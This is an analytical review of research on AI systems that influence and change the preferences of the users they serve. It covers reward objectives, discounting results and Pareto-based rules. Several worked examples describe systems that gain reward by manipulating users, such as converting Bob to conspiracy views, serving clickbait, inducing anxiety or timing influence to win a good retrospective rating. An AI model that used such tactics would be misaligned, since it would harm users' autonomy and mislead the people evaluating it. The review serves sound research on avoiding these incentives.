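Under real-time and final reward, the system's own actions help determine the weights. Over ten steps, constantly influencing Bob yields a real-time reward of $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$, against 100 for inaction. Final reward favors influence even more, because the last action determines which Bob evaluates the entire run. If the system influences Bob throughout, converted Bob awards 1000, and if it leaves him alone, original Bob awards 100. A system maximizing final reward would convert Bob even if there were only one step, whereas one maximizing real-time reward would do so only if there were at least three.

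Initial, natural-shifts and privileged reward fix the weights beforehand, so the system gains nothing by turning the person into someone who would judge its actions more favorably. It can still have other incentives to change the person, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case they call the writer's curse, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he never pursues it on his own. His AI assistant could motivate him to do so, but once he was living as a poet, he would dislike it.

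Under initial reward, the assistant does best by making Derek a poet and keeping him one, because only ambitious Derek's preferences count and that is what he wants. The assistant has no incentive to change Derek's preferences as such, but they change as a side effect of the life that scores highest. Unhappy Derek's −10 at every step has no weight in the score. Carroll and colleagues point out that the loss in real-time reward could be made arbitrarily large.

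### What the six objectives recommend

Carroll and colleagues work out an optimal policy for each objective in five examples. The example of Diana and her personal trainer is mathematically the same as Bob's, so the recommendations are the same, with "nudge" in place of "influence". In the clickbait example, which they solve for runs of fewer than three steps, clickbait pleases a trusting user more than ordinary news does, but it leaves the user disillusioned and harder to please. In the dehydration example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, and the system can raise the target to three or four by making him anxious about dehydration.

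The table assumes that Bob starts as original Bob, Derek as ambitious, and the reader of the news feed as trusting.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News feed | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Leave alone | News, with clickbait at the last step | Leave alone |
| Final | Influence | Influence until the last step, then stop | News | Leave alone |
| Initial | Leave alone | Influence | Clickbait | Raise target to 3 |
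| Natural-shifts | Leave alone | Influence | Clickbait | Raise target to 3 |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Influence | Clickbait for a trusting user | All actions tie |
| Privileged: starting self | Leave alone | Influence | Clickbait | Raise target to 3 |
| Privileged: changed self | Influence | Leave alone | News | Raise target to 4 |

The columns for Bob and Derek are nearly opposite. Trusting the original self protects Bob from conversion but leaves Derek in a life he dislikes, and real-time reward does the reverse. Final reward gives the wrong result in both cases, by Carroll and colleagues' own verdicts. Only privileged reward can get both right, but the designer must already know to privilege the original self for Bob and the changed self for Derek.

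Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that those verdicts are open to dispute. The verdict on Derek is most worth disputing. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and someone who thinks ambitions matter apart from how they feel could reasonably side with initial reward. They would still have to explain why the poet's later aversion should be given no weight.

Under final reward, the assistant should stop encouraging Derek at the last step. Presumably his ambition returns once the encouragement ends, so he is ambitious again when he looks back and approves of all the poetry. This shows how retrospective judgement can go wrong, since an assistant can get a good evaluation by choosing when to stop.

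Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid freezing people as they are, since it allows for changes of mind that were coming anyway. In these examples, though, the person stays the same if the system does nothing, so the objective leads to the same choices as initial reward. Natural-shifts reward also never rewards the system for helping someone improve beyond what they would have managed alone. Initial reward can also preserve a change that someone has already caused. If Bob starts as converted Bob and reverts by chance, the system converts him again. Periodic retraining would not necessarily prevent this, because converted Bob, if asked again, would ask to stay as he is.

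The cooking game shows both dangers. Each delivery shifts the player's taste towards the thing delivered. Suppose the player at first cares only about plates, and each dish takes three onions but only one plate. A robot with real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and delivers onions instead, because a player who cares about onions collects more reward. A robot with initial reward has an incentive to stop the player from ever delivering an onion.

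The water example has a milder form of the writer's curse. At the start, the man rates his situation −1. Raising his target to three units makes him drink the two he first wanted, which is a perfect 0 by his initial standard but −5 by his new, more anxious one.

Myopic reward prevents the system from acting for the sake of later reward, so it leaves original Bob alone. It does not prevent influence that brings immediate reward, as with clickbait. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose each video greedily for its predicted effect on the length of the user's session. That prediction depends on what the system will recommend later in the session. Each time the developers retrain the predictor on the latest behaviour and let the system choose greedily again, they complete one round of policy iteration, a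 standard method for finding the best long-run policy. If the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, repeated rounds converge on the policy a far-sighted learner would find. Real platforms do not fully meet either condition, so how far this happens in practice is an open question.

### When a longer horizon favours influence

Maximizing real-time reward means converting Bob when there are three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of deterministic processes with finitely many states, in which the person has two possible selves. A particular action in some reachable state permanently turns the initial self into the changed one.

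Let $\bar{r}_{\text{changed}}$ be the average real-time reward per step that some policy earns in the long run after the change, and let $\bar{r}_{\text{initial}}$ be the best long-run average of any policy that never triggers it. The theorem states that if

$$\bar{r}_{\text{changed}} - \bar{r}_{\text{initial}} > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then beyond a certain horizon every policy that is optimal for real-time reward changes the person.

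In the proof, reaching the changed self takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of score, so the loss per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. The advantage per step afterwards does not shrink, so over $H$ steps the total lead over any policy that leaves the person alone eventually exceeds $\epsilon H$. Since the process is finite, there are only finitely many such policies, and one horizon is long enough for all of them.

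The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because his conversion wears off when the influence stops, but the arithmetic is the same. If the system influences him, it gets a reward of −100 for one step and then 100 per step instead of 10.

The result is more alarming the more often its condition holds. Adding a large enough constant to the changed self's rewards always makes the condition hold, so the arbitrary level of those rewards can determine whether the system changes the person.

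The theorem does not imply that shorter horizons are safe or that longer ones always make things worse. In another of Carroll and colleagues' constructions, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative. Changing the person is impossible within one step, worse than inaction for horizons of two to five, better for horizons of six to fifteen, and worse again from sixteen. They also build a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and no even one. YouTube lengthened its recommender's horizon partly to discourage clickbait, whose harms show up later, but a longer horizon could also let a system learn how to make people addicted.

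### The case for real-time reward

A defender of real-time reward can accept all of this and reply that if converted Bob really does get 100 from each step and original Bob only 10, then converting him is right, and our reluctance shows that we don't believe the numbers. This reply has some merit. Only one self lives through each moment, and it is not obvious why a past self should overrule the present one. Also, of the six objectives, only real-time reward and a well-chosen privileged self spare Derek.

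Carroll and colleagues reply that the defence rests on two contested assumptions. The first is additivity, the assumption that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments. The philosopher James Griffin criticized this as the "totting-up" model of well-being. Carroll and colleagues can't object to it strongly, since all their own objectives add up rewards too. They note that the assumption becomes harmless under their whole-history construction, which scores the life once, at the end. But a defender who adopts that construction gives up the moment-by-moment scoring that made real-time reward attractive.

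The other assumption is that one self's points are worth the same as another's. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any available method of learning rewards is accurate enough to support such comparisons, though they don't deny that the comparisons could make sense. This objection is the harder one to answer, because choice data don't determine the level or scale of each self's rewards.

The defender might answer that original Bob's numbers are wrong. If he dreaded spending a long time as a conspiracy theorist, he would have given the first step of influence a much lower score. With ten steps, anything below −800 would make inaction the better policy. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Original Bob would be setting his score in response to converted Bob's, and converted Bob could do the same. If original Bob lowers his score to −900, converted Bob need only raise his from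 100 to 112 per step to make influence optimal again, since $-900 + 9 \times 112 = 108$ and inaction earns 100. Original Bob would then lower his further, and the adjustments would never end. A method that takes rewards from people's reports would have to prevent this, and it is hard to see what would count as a sincere report from a self whose main wish is that the other should not exist.

### Letting each self set the weights

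The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person facing such a choice should maximize a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. As Carroll and colleagues describe the view, a self's local utility records its values at a time, and its global utility, which should guide decisions, gives some weight to the local utilities of other times. They consider this a significant advance, but note that if a person reassesses the weights at each step of a decision, even reasonable weights can produce plans that the person then abandons. For example, if Derek always gives most of the weight to his present self, ambitious Derek plans a lifetime of poetry, and unhappy Derek drops the plan as soon as he has begun it. Fixing the weights once would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which self fixes them. Carroll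 and colleagues also doubt that weights and utilities can be cleanly separated. Original Bob's −100 may already include his low opinion of converted Bob's happiness, in which case a low weight on converted Bob would count the same disapproval twice.

### Weights that nobody chose

Developers seldom choose weights for a user's different selves, but training can still impose them. Carroll and colleagues show that the same method can match different objectives depending on what counts as a step. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, treating each word or word fragment as a step resembles final reward, because the rater judges the response after reading it. Treating each turn of the conversation as a step resembles myopic reward, because training optimizes only the next response. Training a system to maximize the total of thumbs-up ratings given after every turn of a conversation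 would be closer to real-time reward.

These matches hold only under generous assumptions, including that the system can infer the rater's cognitive state from what it observes. If it can't, the learned reward blends the judgements of many people in many states of mind. The result is in effect a privileged reward for a self that nobody has ever been, with weights that depend on who gave feedback and when.

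A related trade-off, between immediate and long-term well-being, is easier to measure. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the dilemmas that arise within a single person, and argues that such dilemmas become more pressing as people form lasting relationships with AI systems. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a benchmark that tests this trade-off. In each of its 250 scenarios, written with the help of GPT-4o, a user has a long-term goal and an immediate preference that gets in its way. One user, for example, wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts to a gradual build-up.

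In the longest test, one instance of the language model Qwen3 235B gave advice while another played the user and pushed back for ten rounds. A third model classified each reply as serving the goal or giving way to the preference. The adviser gave way significantly more often as the rounds went on. Telling it about the user's personality and background made no significant difference by itself. But it gave way significantly more often when the simulated user worked that background into the arguments, citing personal experiences and family relationships, than when the pushback was generic.

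The test used one model and simulated users, and its prompt gave the adviser reasons to please the user, such as satisfaction and retention, as well as reasons to be honest. It is therefore better evidence that persistence can shift a model's priorities than of how often this happens with real users.

It also measures a conflict at one time, not a change of preference. Kelley and Riedl instruct the simulated user to keep wanting the goal throughout while resisting what it requires. In a DR-MDP, both objectives belong to one self with a single $\theta$, and the weight the adviser implicitly gives to each drifts. Alice's request for fast food could be a case of this kind, if she is merely hungry and still wants to be healthy, but she might send the assistant exactly the same message if she had stopped caring about her health altogether.

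## Selves that differ in patience or belief

So far every self has counted all the steps equally. If each self instead discounts the future at its own rate, a system that gives the selves the same weights every day can make a sensible plan and never carry it out, even though no self's preferences have changed.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with a procrastinator who has two motives, work and play. Treat each motive as a self and give the two equal weight. The working self gets 0.3 from each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The playful self gets 0.5 from each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. Four plans compare as follows:

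| Plan | Working self | Playful self | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 2.70 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 2.43 | 0.75 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Today, play is worth 0.50 and work 0.30, but seen from today, play tomorrow is worth only 0.25 and work tomorrow 0.27. Work's relative advantage grows each day after that. Three days ahead, discounting shrinks the working self's rewards to 0.729 of their size and the playful self's to 0.125, so the plan in effect gives the working self almost six times as much weight.

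Tomorrow, an agent that starts again from equal weights compares 0.50 with 0.30 and plays. It does the same every day after that, forever, which gives the worst of the four outcomes. The person hasn't changed their mind, because each day the equal-weight sum is still 3.00 for permanent work and 1.00 for permanent play. The agent abandons its plan because it keeps the weights the same, unlike Derek, who abandoned his because he kept shifting weight to his current self.

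### The impossibility result

Pitis shows that the trouble is general. He asks for a combined preference that satisfies four axioms:

- **Expected utility.** The combined preference obeys the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choice under uncertainty, so the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes.
- **Dynamic consistency.** If two plans begin with the same action, the preference between them is the same before and after that action.
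- **Pareto indifference.** If every self is indifferent between two plans, so is the combined preference.
- **Technical conditions.** The method must work for any preferences that the selves may have, and every self must be able to affect the result.

Each self's preferences have to satisfy only the first two of the four axioms. If there are three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two, then no combined preference satisfies all four axioms for every possible set of selves.

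The proof compares two ways of calculating the same quantity. Take two plans that share a first action, and let $D_i$ be the difference in their value to self $i$ once that action is over. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi says that expected utility and Pareto indifference together force the combined value to be a weighted sum with fixed weights $w_i$. One can therefore discount each self's difference at its own rate and then add, or add first and then discount at the combined rate $\gamma_\Sigma$. The results must agree:

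$$w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2 = \gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2).$$

Since the agent can randomize between plans, self 1 can be indifferent when self 2 is not. Then $D_1 = 0$, and the equation reduces to $\gamma_2 = \gamma_\Sigma$. Swapping the selves gives $\gamma_1 = \gamma_\Sigma$. For the procrastinator, the combined discount factor would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9. If the selves are equally patient, there is no contradiction and fixed weights work.

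Each self's reward is Markovian, but the combined reward must also depend on the past. For example, the procrastinator's problem has only one state, so under any Markovian reward either permanent work or permanent play is optimal, and "play exactly once" can never be the only optimal policy. The first of Roijers and colleagues' two steps for reducing several objectives to one works here, since the scalarization is a sum, but the second fails because no ordinary MDP on the original states reproduces that sum.

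MOMDPs with a separate discount factor for each objective are common. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, formulates the training of tool-using agents as one.

### Weights that carry over

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each self's weight by that self's discount factor:

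$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\gamma_i.$$

After one day of play the weights are 0.9 and 0.5. Work is now worth $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ and play $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the agent works, as planned. The state needs only one extra number per objective, not the agent's whole history. When the discount factors are constant, as they are here, a count of the days is enough.

The agent's choices depend only on the ratio between the weights, and the theorem doesn't determine the weights' overall scale or the combined discount factor. Pitis calls this a normative question and doesn't answer it, but one option he mentions is to rescale the weights so that they always sum to 1. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) derives the same rule for a group that saves and consumes together, where the group's discount factor is the weighted average of its members' discount factors. For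 the procrastinator, this average starts at 0.70 and rises to 0.76, 0.81 and 0.84, approaching 0.9 as the playful self's weight shrinks.

Economists had already encountered the underlying problem. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) consider a couple with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 who add up their utilities. The couple prefer 10 units today to 15 tomorrow (a total utility of 20 against 19.5), but 15 units in two days to 10 tomorrow (13.35 against 13). Jackson and Yariv prove that any method of combining such preferences that respects unanimity is either dictatorial or inconsistent over time, and they suggest that one person with several motives may be inconsistent for the same reason. They also asked laboratory subjects to choose payments on behalf of people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were biased towards the present, and fewer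 than 2% were consistent.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that this definition of consistency also requires the group to rank future prospects in the same way whatever the date. Without that requirement, a group can be consistent without a dictator, provided its members' weights shrink in proportion to their discount factors, which is Pitis's rule.

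Millner and Heal also make the rule look less strange. Suppose each member cares about their total utility from the beginning onward, discounted from that date, and the weights on these totals never change. The past is fixed, so a decision can affect only the remaining part of each total, which by now is heavily discounted for the impatient members. The weights can therefore stay constant as long as utility is always discounted from the original date.

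### Should the first plan bind?

After ten days the working self has more than 350 times the weight of the playful self. The agent is consistent only because its first-day preferences determine everything that follows. Pitis accepts this criticism of his own remedy and argues that nobody should be stuck with the preferences of their ancestors.

He suggests two compromises. The agent could reset the weights every $N$ steps, but then the procrastinator plays every $N$ days. Or it could use what he calls historical discounting, in which each new weight is a mixture of the inherited weight, with share $\eta$, and a fresh one, with share $1-\eta$. He tests this on a procrastinator whose tastes do change. Over the first ten days, the taste for daily play gives way to a more patient taste for occasional play. The last column shows what each course of action is worth by the standards of the first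 day:

| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At $\eta = 0.9$ the first day's planner loses only 3% of the best possible value, and the policy still follows the later tastes after about two weeks. The loss is this small only because the first planner hardly cares about the distant future. Original Bob, who minds a conspiracy video as much at step ten as at step one, would lose a great deal by handing over control.

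Millner and Heal hold that choice data cannot show whether a group should keep to its first plan or start afresh at each date, because a person with a constant discount factor does both at once. They find starting afresh problematic for a group whose members stay the same, and more plausible between generations. On that view, work and play should keep to their first plan, because both are present throughout the procrastinator's life and so resemble a stable group. Earlier and later selves replace one another, so they are more like generations.

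### Computing the consistent plan

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent extension. It takes the sum of everyone's discounted rewards as the objective and studies how hard it is to maximize. In its example, two people with discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3 own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at a cost of $1 million each and earn $6 million each in every later year. The patient owner would expand at once, while the impatient one would never expand. The sum is highest if they wait two years, at about $14.1 million, compared with $13.5 million if they never expand. Owners who redid the calculation every year would always find that they should wait two more years, so they would never expand.

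Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only the current state and a count of the steps, and that after some date it follows the most patient party and uses the others only to break ties. Their algorithm finds this final policy first, then works backwards from the date it takes effect. It runs in polynomial time unless two discount factors are extremely close. In one of their examples, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it takes 762 steps to reach the final policy. Forbidding memory doesn't make the problem easier, since deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known or expected.

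All of this concerns weighted sums. For nonlinear rules such as maximin, *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither SER nor ESR can handle a problem in which effects on the user's utility play out over different timescales.

### Principals who disagree about the facts

Fixed weights also fail when the parties have different beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two people who jointly commission a machine. Each has a utility function and a model of the world, and each knows what the other believes. In the paper's example, the machine will divide a cake between them. Each person values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90% sure the cake will look red to the machine, and the other is 90% sure it will look green.

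Both would welcome a bet in which the first person gets the whole cake if it looks red and the second gets it if it looks green. Each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ from the bet, compared with 20 from sharing. No machine that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can give them both 27. If the weights are fairly even, the machine splits the cake, and if they are lopsided, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

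Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, it maximizes the following sum at every point:

$$w_1 P_1(o \mid do(a))\,E_1[U_1] + w_2 P_2(o \mid do(a))\,E_2[U_2].$$

Here $P_i(o \mid do(a))$ is the probability that person $i$'s model assigned to the observations so far, given the actions the machine took, and $E_i[U_i]$ is the utility that person now expects under their own beliefs. Priority therefore moves towards whoever predicted the observations better. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, the ratio of the weights becomes nine to one, and the machine gives the first person the cake.

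Because the machine can randomize between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. The proof treats these weights as the odds of a hidden coin that determines both whose model of the world is true and whose utility counts. As the machine observes the world, Bayesian updating changes the odds and therefore the weights. If the two people have the same beliefs, every observation is equally probable for both, so the weights stay fixed. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this special case is Harsanyi's fixed-weight formula.

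Good predictors get priority because both parties accepted the bet, not because their values are better. Whether a machine should honour such an agreement is debatable. After the bet, one person has 30 and the other has nothing, while sharing would have given them 40 in total. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses the general worry that differences in belief and in taste can cancel out and produce a spurious consensus, as when two duellists both want to fight because each is sure of winning. Pitis would rather evaluate everyone's preferences using one set of probabilities, since the bargained outcome is worse for the group when the machine knows more than its principals.

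### When the principals are one person

The results on patience apply most easily to one person when the selves are coexisting motives. Pitis explicitly allows for a single individual's competing interests. A system that serves such a person has to keep track of how far each motive's weight has fallen, or it will recommend procrastination.

Critch's result is relevant because a cognitive state $\theta$ can include beliefs. Under this result, converted Bob loses priority if his theories predict events badly, which might be a reason to side with original Bob that the two reward functions don't provide. But converted Bob loses no priority for a conspiracy theory that makes no testable predictions. Critch suggests that if a person were a mixture of several outlooks, this kind of updating might feel to that person like discovering the answer to a moral question.

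Successive selves fit the theorem less well, because a later self's beliefs come from the same observations that are supposed to test them. Suppose ten independent events occur that the earlier self gave an even chance each. A later self who remembers them all gives them a probability of 1, so scoring both selves on these events would shift the weights toward the later self by a factor of 1,024 through hindsight alone. If the two selves differ only in the evidence they have seen, they share starting beliefs and the weights shouldn't move.

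A future self also can't take part in the negotiations. Critch notes that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal, so his theorem doesn't rule out the present self claiming all the weight.

Both theorems also assume a fixed list of objectives that the agent cannot alter. Even in Pitis's example of changing tastes, the change follows a schedule that the agent's actions don't affect. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case in which the principals keep some control over the system after its creation. An assistant that can change its user also needs a rule for when a new self's discounting begins. If an impatient self with a discount factor of 0.5 is on the list from the start, its weight at step three is 0.125. If its discounting begins only when it comes into existence at step three, its weight at that step is 1, eight times as much. The assistant can decide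 whether and when that self comes into existence.

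## Policies that every self accepts

The rules that choose one policy for several selves need weights, a common scale or a baseline. A Pareto front needs none of these. It is the set of return vectors that Pareto-optimal policies earn, and finding it only requires comparing a self's total under one policy with the same self's total under another. Multiplying converted Bob's rewards by ten, or adding a thousand to each of them, moves the points but leaves the same policies on the front. Choice data fix neither the scale nor the level of a self's rewards, so this is a real advantage. (The vector here is the all-steps vector, where each entry means the same thing under every policy.)

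A front also lets the people affected by a system choose between policies, instead of leaving the choice to engineers. Hayes and colleagues object to the usual practice, in which engineers adjust a single reward function until the system's behaviour looks acceptable. The engineers are guessing what the people affected want, and they stop at the first tolerable result, which may be far from the best one. For example, one study trained a controller to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly, using a single reward that combined the two aims, and got acceptable results. A second study tried several ways of combining them and found some better policies. If the objectives are selves, a front would let people see what each self gains and loses before anyone sets a weight.

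### Computing a front

One method works backwards from the last step, as in an ordinary MDP, but keeps a set of vectors instead of a single number. In Bob's example, each vector lists original Bob's entry first. At the last step, inaction gives (10, −100) and influence gives (−100, 100). Neither dominates the other, so the method keeps both. With two steps left, combining each action with each of these vectors gives (20, −200), (−90, 0) and (−200, 200). The middle vector results from taking one of each action, in either order. With three steps left, there are four vectors.

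At each stage, the method deletes every dominated vector, because replacing a dominated continuation with a better one improves the whole policy. In the example where both selves prefer inaction, the vectors at the last step are (5, 25) for inaction and (0, 20) for the alternative. The first dominates the second, so the method keeps only inaction.

In larger problems these sets can become unmanageable. The convex coverage set is smaller and contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights. To find it for two selves, one can solve an ordinary MDP at each extreme of the weights, find the weight at which the two resulting policies tie, and solve again at that weight. If this produces a better policy, one adds it to the set and checks the new ties in the same way. The set is complete when no tie produces a better policy. In the ten-step version of Bob's problem, the extremes give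 constant inaction and constant influence, which tie when original Bob's weight is 20/31. Every other policy also scores about −290 at that weight, so these two policies are enough.

A convex coverage set can omit Pareto-optimal policies. Suppose three policies earn two selves (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, but under any weights that sum to 1, one of the first two scores at least 5, while the third scores 4. If only averages matter, the omission does no harm, because a coin toss between the first two earns (5, 5) on average. But in any single life, one self gets 10 and the other gets 0, so someone might reasonably prefer the third policy, which gives each self 4.

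### When nothing is dominated

In Bob's case, the Pareto front doesn't narrow the choice of policy, because no policy dominates any other. Let $n$ be the expected number of influenced steps out of ten. Original Bob's total is $100 - 110n$ and converted Bob's is $200n - 1000$. A policy with a higher $n$ is therefore better for converted Bob and worse for original Bob, and policies with the same $n$ earn the same vector. Constant inaction, constant influence and every mixture of the two are Pareto-optimal, and the front is a straight line from (100, −1000) to (−1000, 1000).

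The two Bobs are an extreme case because their rankings are exactly opposed. But adding selves makes dominance less common in other problems too, since one policy dominates another only if no self prefers the other. If each self ranked two policies by tossing a coin, one policy would dominate the other half the time with two selves, and one time in 512 with ten. Ties aside, a new self can make a dominated policy undominated, but can't make an undominated policy dominated. Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, a critique of Pareto methods in engineering design, cite this decline in dominance as a known limitation when there are many objectives.

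Real selves share a history and often agree, so how much they differ matters more than how many there are. In the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe, a finished dish is worth 25 points to every self. If a run produces $D$ dishes and the player delivers $O$ onions and $P$ plates, the self with taste $\theta$ scores it

$$25D + \theta O + (1-\theta)P.$$

This is a straight line in $\theta$. If the selves with the lowest and highest $\theta$ both prefer one policy to another, so does every self in between. A vector with 1,024 entries is therefore no harder to improve than one with two.

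### Doing at least as well as inaction

Carroll and colleagues cut the front down by comparing every policy with inaction. They call a policy unambiguously desirable (UD) if every self rates it at least as highly as the inaction policy. If $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total that self $\theta$ gives to policy $\pi$ over all the steps, the condition is

$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

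This test still compares each self only with itself. A policy that influences the person can pass, provided no self would rather the system had done nothing. Inaction always passes, so the set of passing policies is never empty. To avoid settling for inaction when something better is available, Carroll and colleagues also require Pareto efficiency within that set, and they call the combination ParetoUD. Any policy that dominates a passing policy must also pass, so the ParetoUD policies are the part of the full Pareto front where no self falls below its inaction total.

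Influence may be the main reason to build a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot, so avoiding it altogether could defeat the purpose. Nobody has a general account of which influence is legitimate, so ParetoUD relies on agreement among the selves instead. Carroll and colleagues point out that each of the other objectives they compare can lead to a policy that makes some self worse off than if the system did not exist.

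Their example is Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. There is one step, in which the system can persuade Taylor to take up either career or can do nothing, leaving Taylor stuck. The numbers below are illustrative, but they follow the rankings that Carroll and colleagues describe:

| | Stuck Taylor | Cook Taylor | Teacher Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
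| It persuades Taylor to cook | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| It persuades Taylor to teach | 10 | 5 | 10 |

No option is best for all three selves, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But each self prefers both careers to staying stuck, so both kinds of persuasion are UD. Neither dominates the other, so both are also ParetoUD, as is a coin toss between them. Inaction is UD but not ParetoUD, and the same is true of any policy that leaves some chance of staying stuck.

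Taylor's case is unusual in giving the system something to do. For the five examples in which Carroll and colleagues compare all their objectives, ParetoUD gives these results:

| Example | ParetoUD policy | Carroll and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Leave him alone | Desirable |
| Derek | Leave him alone | Desirable |
| News feed | Ordinary news, the default | Desirable |
| Diana | Leave her alone | Roughly desirable |
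| Water | Raise the target to 3 | Hard to assess |

ParetoUD spares both Bob and Derek, as choosing the right privileged self would, but the designer does not need to know which self to trust. In four cases out of five, it does this by having the system do nothing. Original Bob loses 110 points with each step of influence, so he accepts none.

In the water example the system does act, but it ignores the harm of the anxiety it causes. The higher target makes the man drink the two units he first wanted. His original self prefers this, and the anxious self would also rather drink two units than one, so both accept the policy. The anxiety doesn't affect the comparison because it is part of the anxious self's score under every policy, including inaction, even though the man would never have become anxious if the system had done nothing. Ignoring the level of each self's rewards stops a system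 from gaining by creating a self that gives high numbers to everything, but it also makes the system indifferent to creating a miserable one.

### Deals and nudges

Carroll and colleagues took the idea of unambiguous desirability from individual rationality in game theory, also called a participation constraint. A deal is individually rational if no party would do better by leaving it. Here the deal is the policy, and leaving it means inaction. The analogy is imperfect because a party who leaves a deal still exists, but Converted Bob, who would gain from every step of influence, never exists if there is no deal.

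A closer parallel comes from the debate about nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options, such as listing the healthy food first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, when judging with full information and without bias. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) takes up an objection from L. A. Paul and Sunstein that some nudges produce the values by which the person then approves of them. If a government nudges someone who wants to remain child-free into adopting, the new parent may bond with the child and be glad of the nudge. The nudge then passes the test, yet it hardly seems legitimate, and judging Bob's case by final reward has the same problem.

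An obvious repair is to require the person's approval both before and after. Pettigrew considers and rejects this version. His own test, as Carroll and colleagues summarize it, also requires approval at both times, but bases that approval on the person's global utility, which already gives some weight to their values at other times. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalization of Pettigrew's test to policies with many steps. In one respect it is closer to the version he rejects, because it uses each self's own reward function. It matches his test in this respect only if those functions already include the person's concern for their other selves.

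Over a single step, a global utility that weights both of Diana's selves equally gives a nudge to exercise 0 and inaction −45. If she holds that global utility before and after, the nudge is acceptable. Under UD, tired Diana blocks it. But Bob's numbers are the same as Diana's, so his conversion would also be acceptable under equal weights. Giving him different weights would prevent that, but it would require the judgement that UD was meant to avoid.

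The two approaches also treat bias differently. Pettigrew discusses a worker who is nudged to raise a monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether the worker would approve under ideal conditions depends on whether those conditions remove a strong tendency to discount the future, and theorists disagree about whether such discounting is irrational. UD avoids that dispute because it takes each $R_\theta$ as it is, but it therefore gives a passing appetite the same veto as a considered value.

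Pettigrew points out that some people would rather make their own mistakes than have someone steer them to a better choice. Respecting them means testing whether they are glad of the nudge itself as well as the result. A DR-MDP can represent this because $R_\theta$ depends on both the system's action and the outcome. If stuck Taylor took 15 points off for being talked into a career, both careers would be worth −5 to that self, and only inaction would pass.

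### A veto for every self

If inaction is strictly the best policy for even one self, no other policy is UD. Carroll and colleagues accept that this will often happen, and suggest that designers ask whether to build a system that has no room to do unambiguous good. This advice is sensible for a conspiracy feed, but less so for Diana's trainer, because the self who blocks the nudge is tired and on the couch.

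Each self added to the list can rule out more policies. If Taylor had a fourth possible self, who had come to enjoy having no career and preferred staying stuck to both alternatives, the system would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues also consider adding selves that no policy can reach, such as an ideally informed version of the person. Each addition would make UD harder to satisfy, because there would be one more self to please, but would make Pareto efficiency easier, because the new self might prefer a policy that would otherwise be dominated. The result therefore depends heavily on which selves belong in the set.

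These vetoes matter less when the selves share a large interest. In the cooking game, suppose a robot helps the player finish one more dish than they would have alone, which gives every self 25 points. Even if the player delivers 25 fewer onions and 25 fewer plates as a result, no self loses more than it gains, so all 1,024 selves accept the policy.

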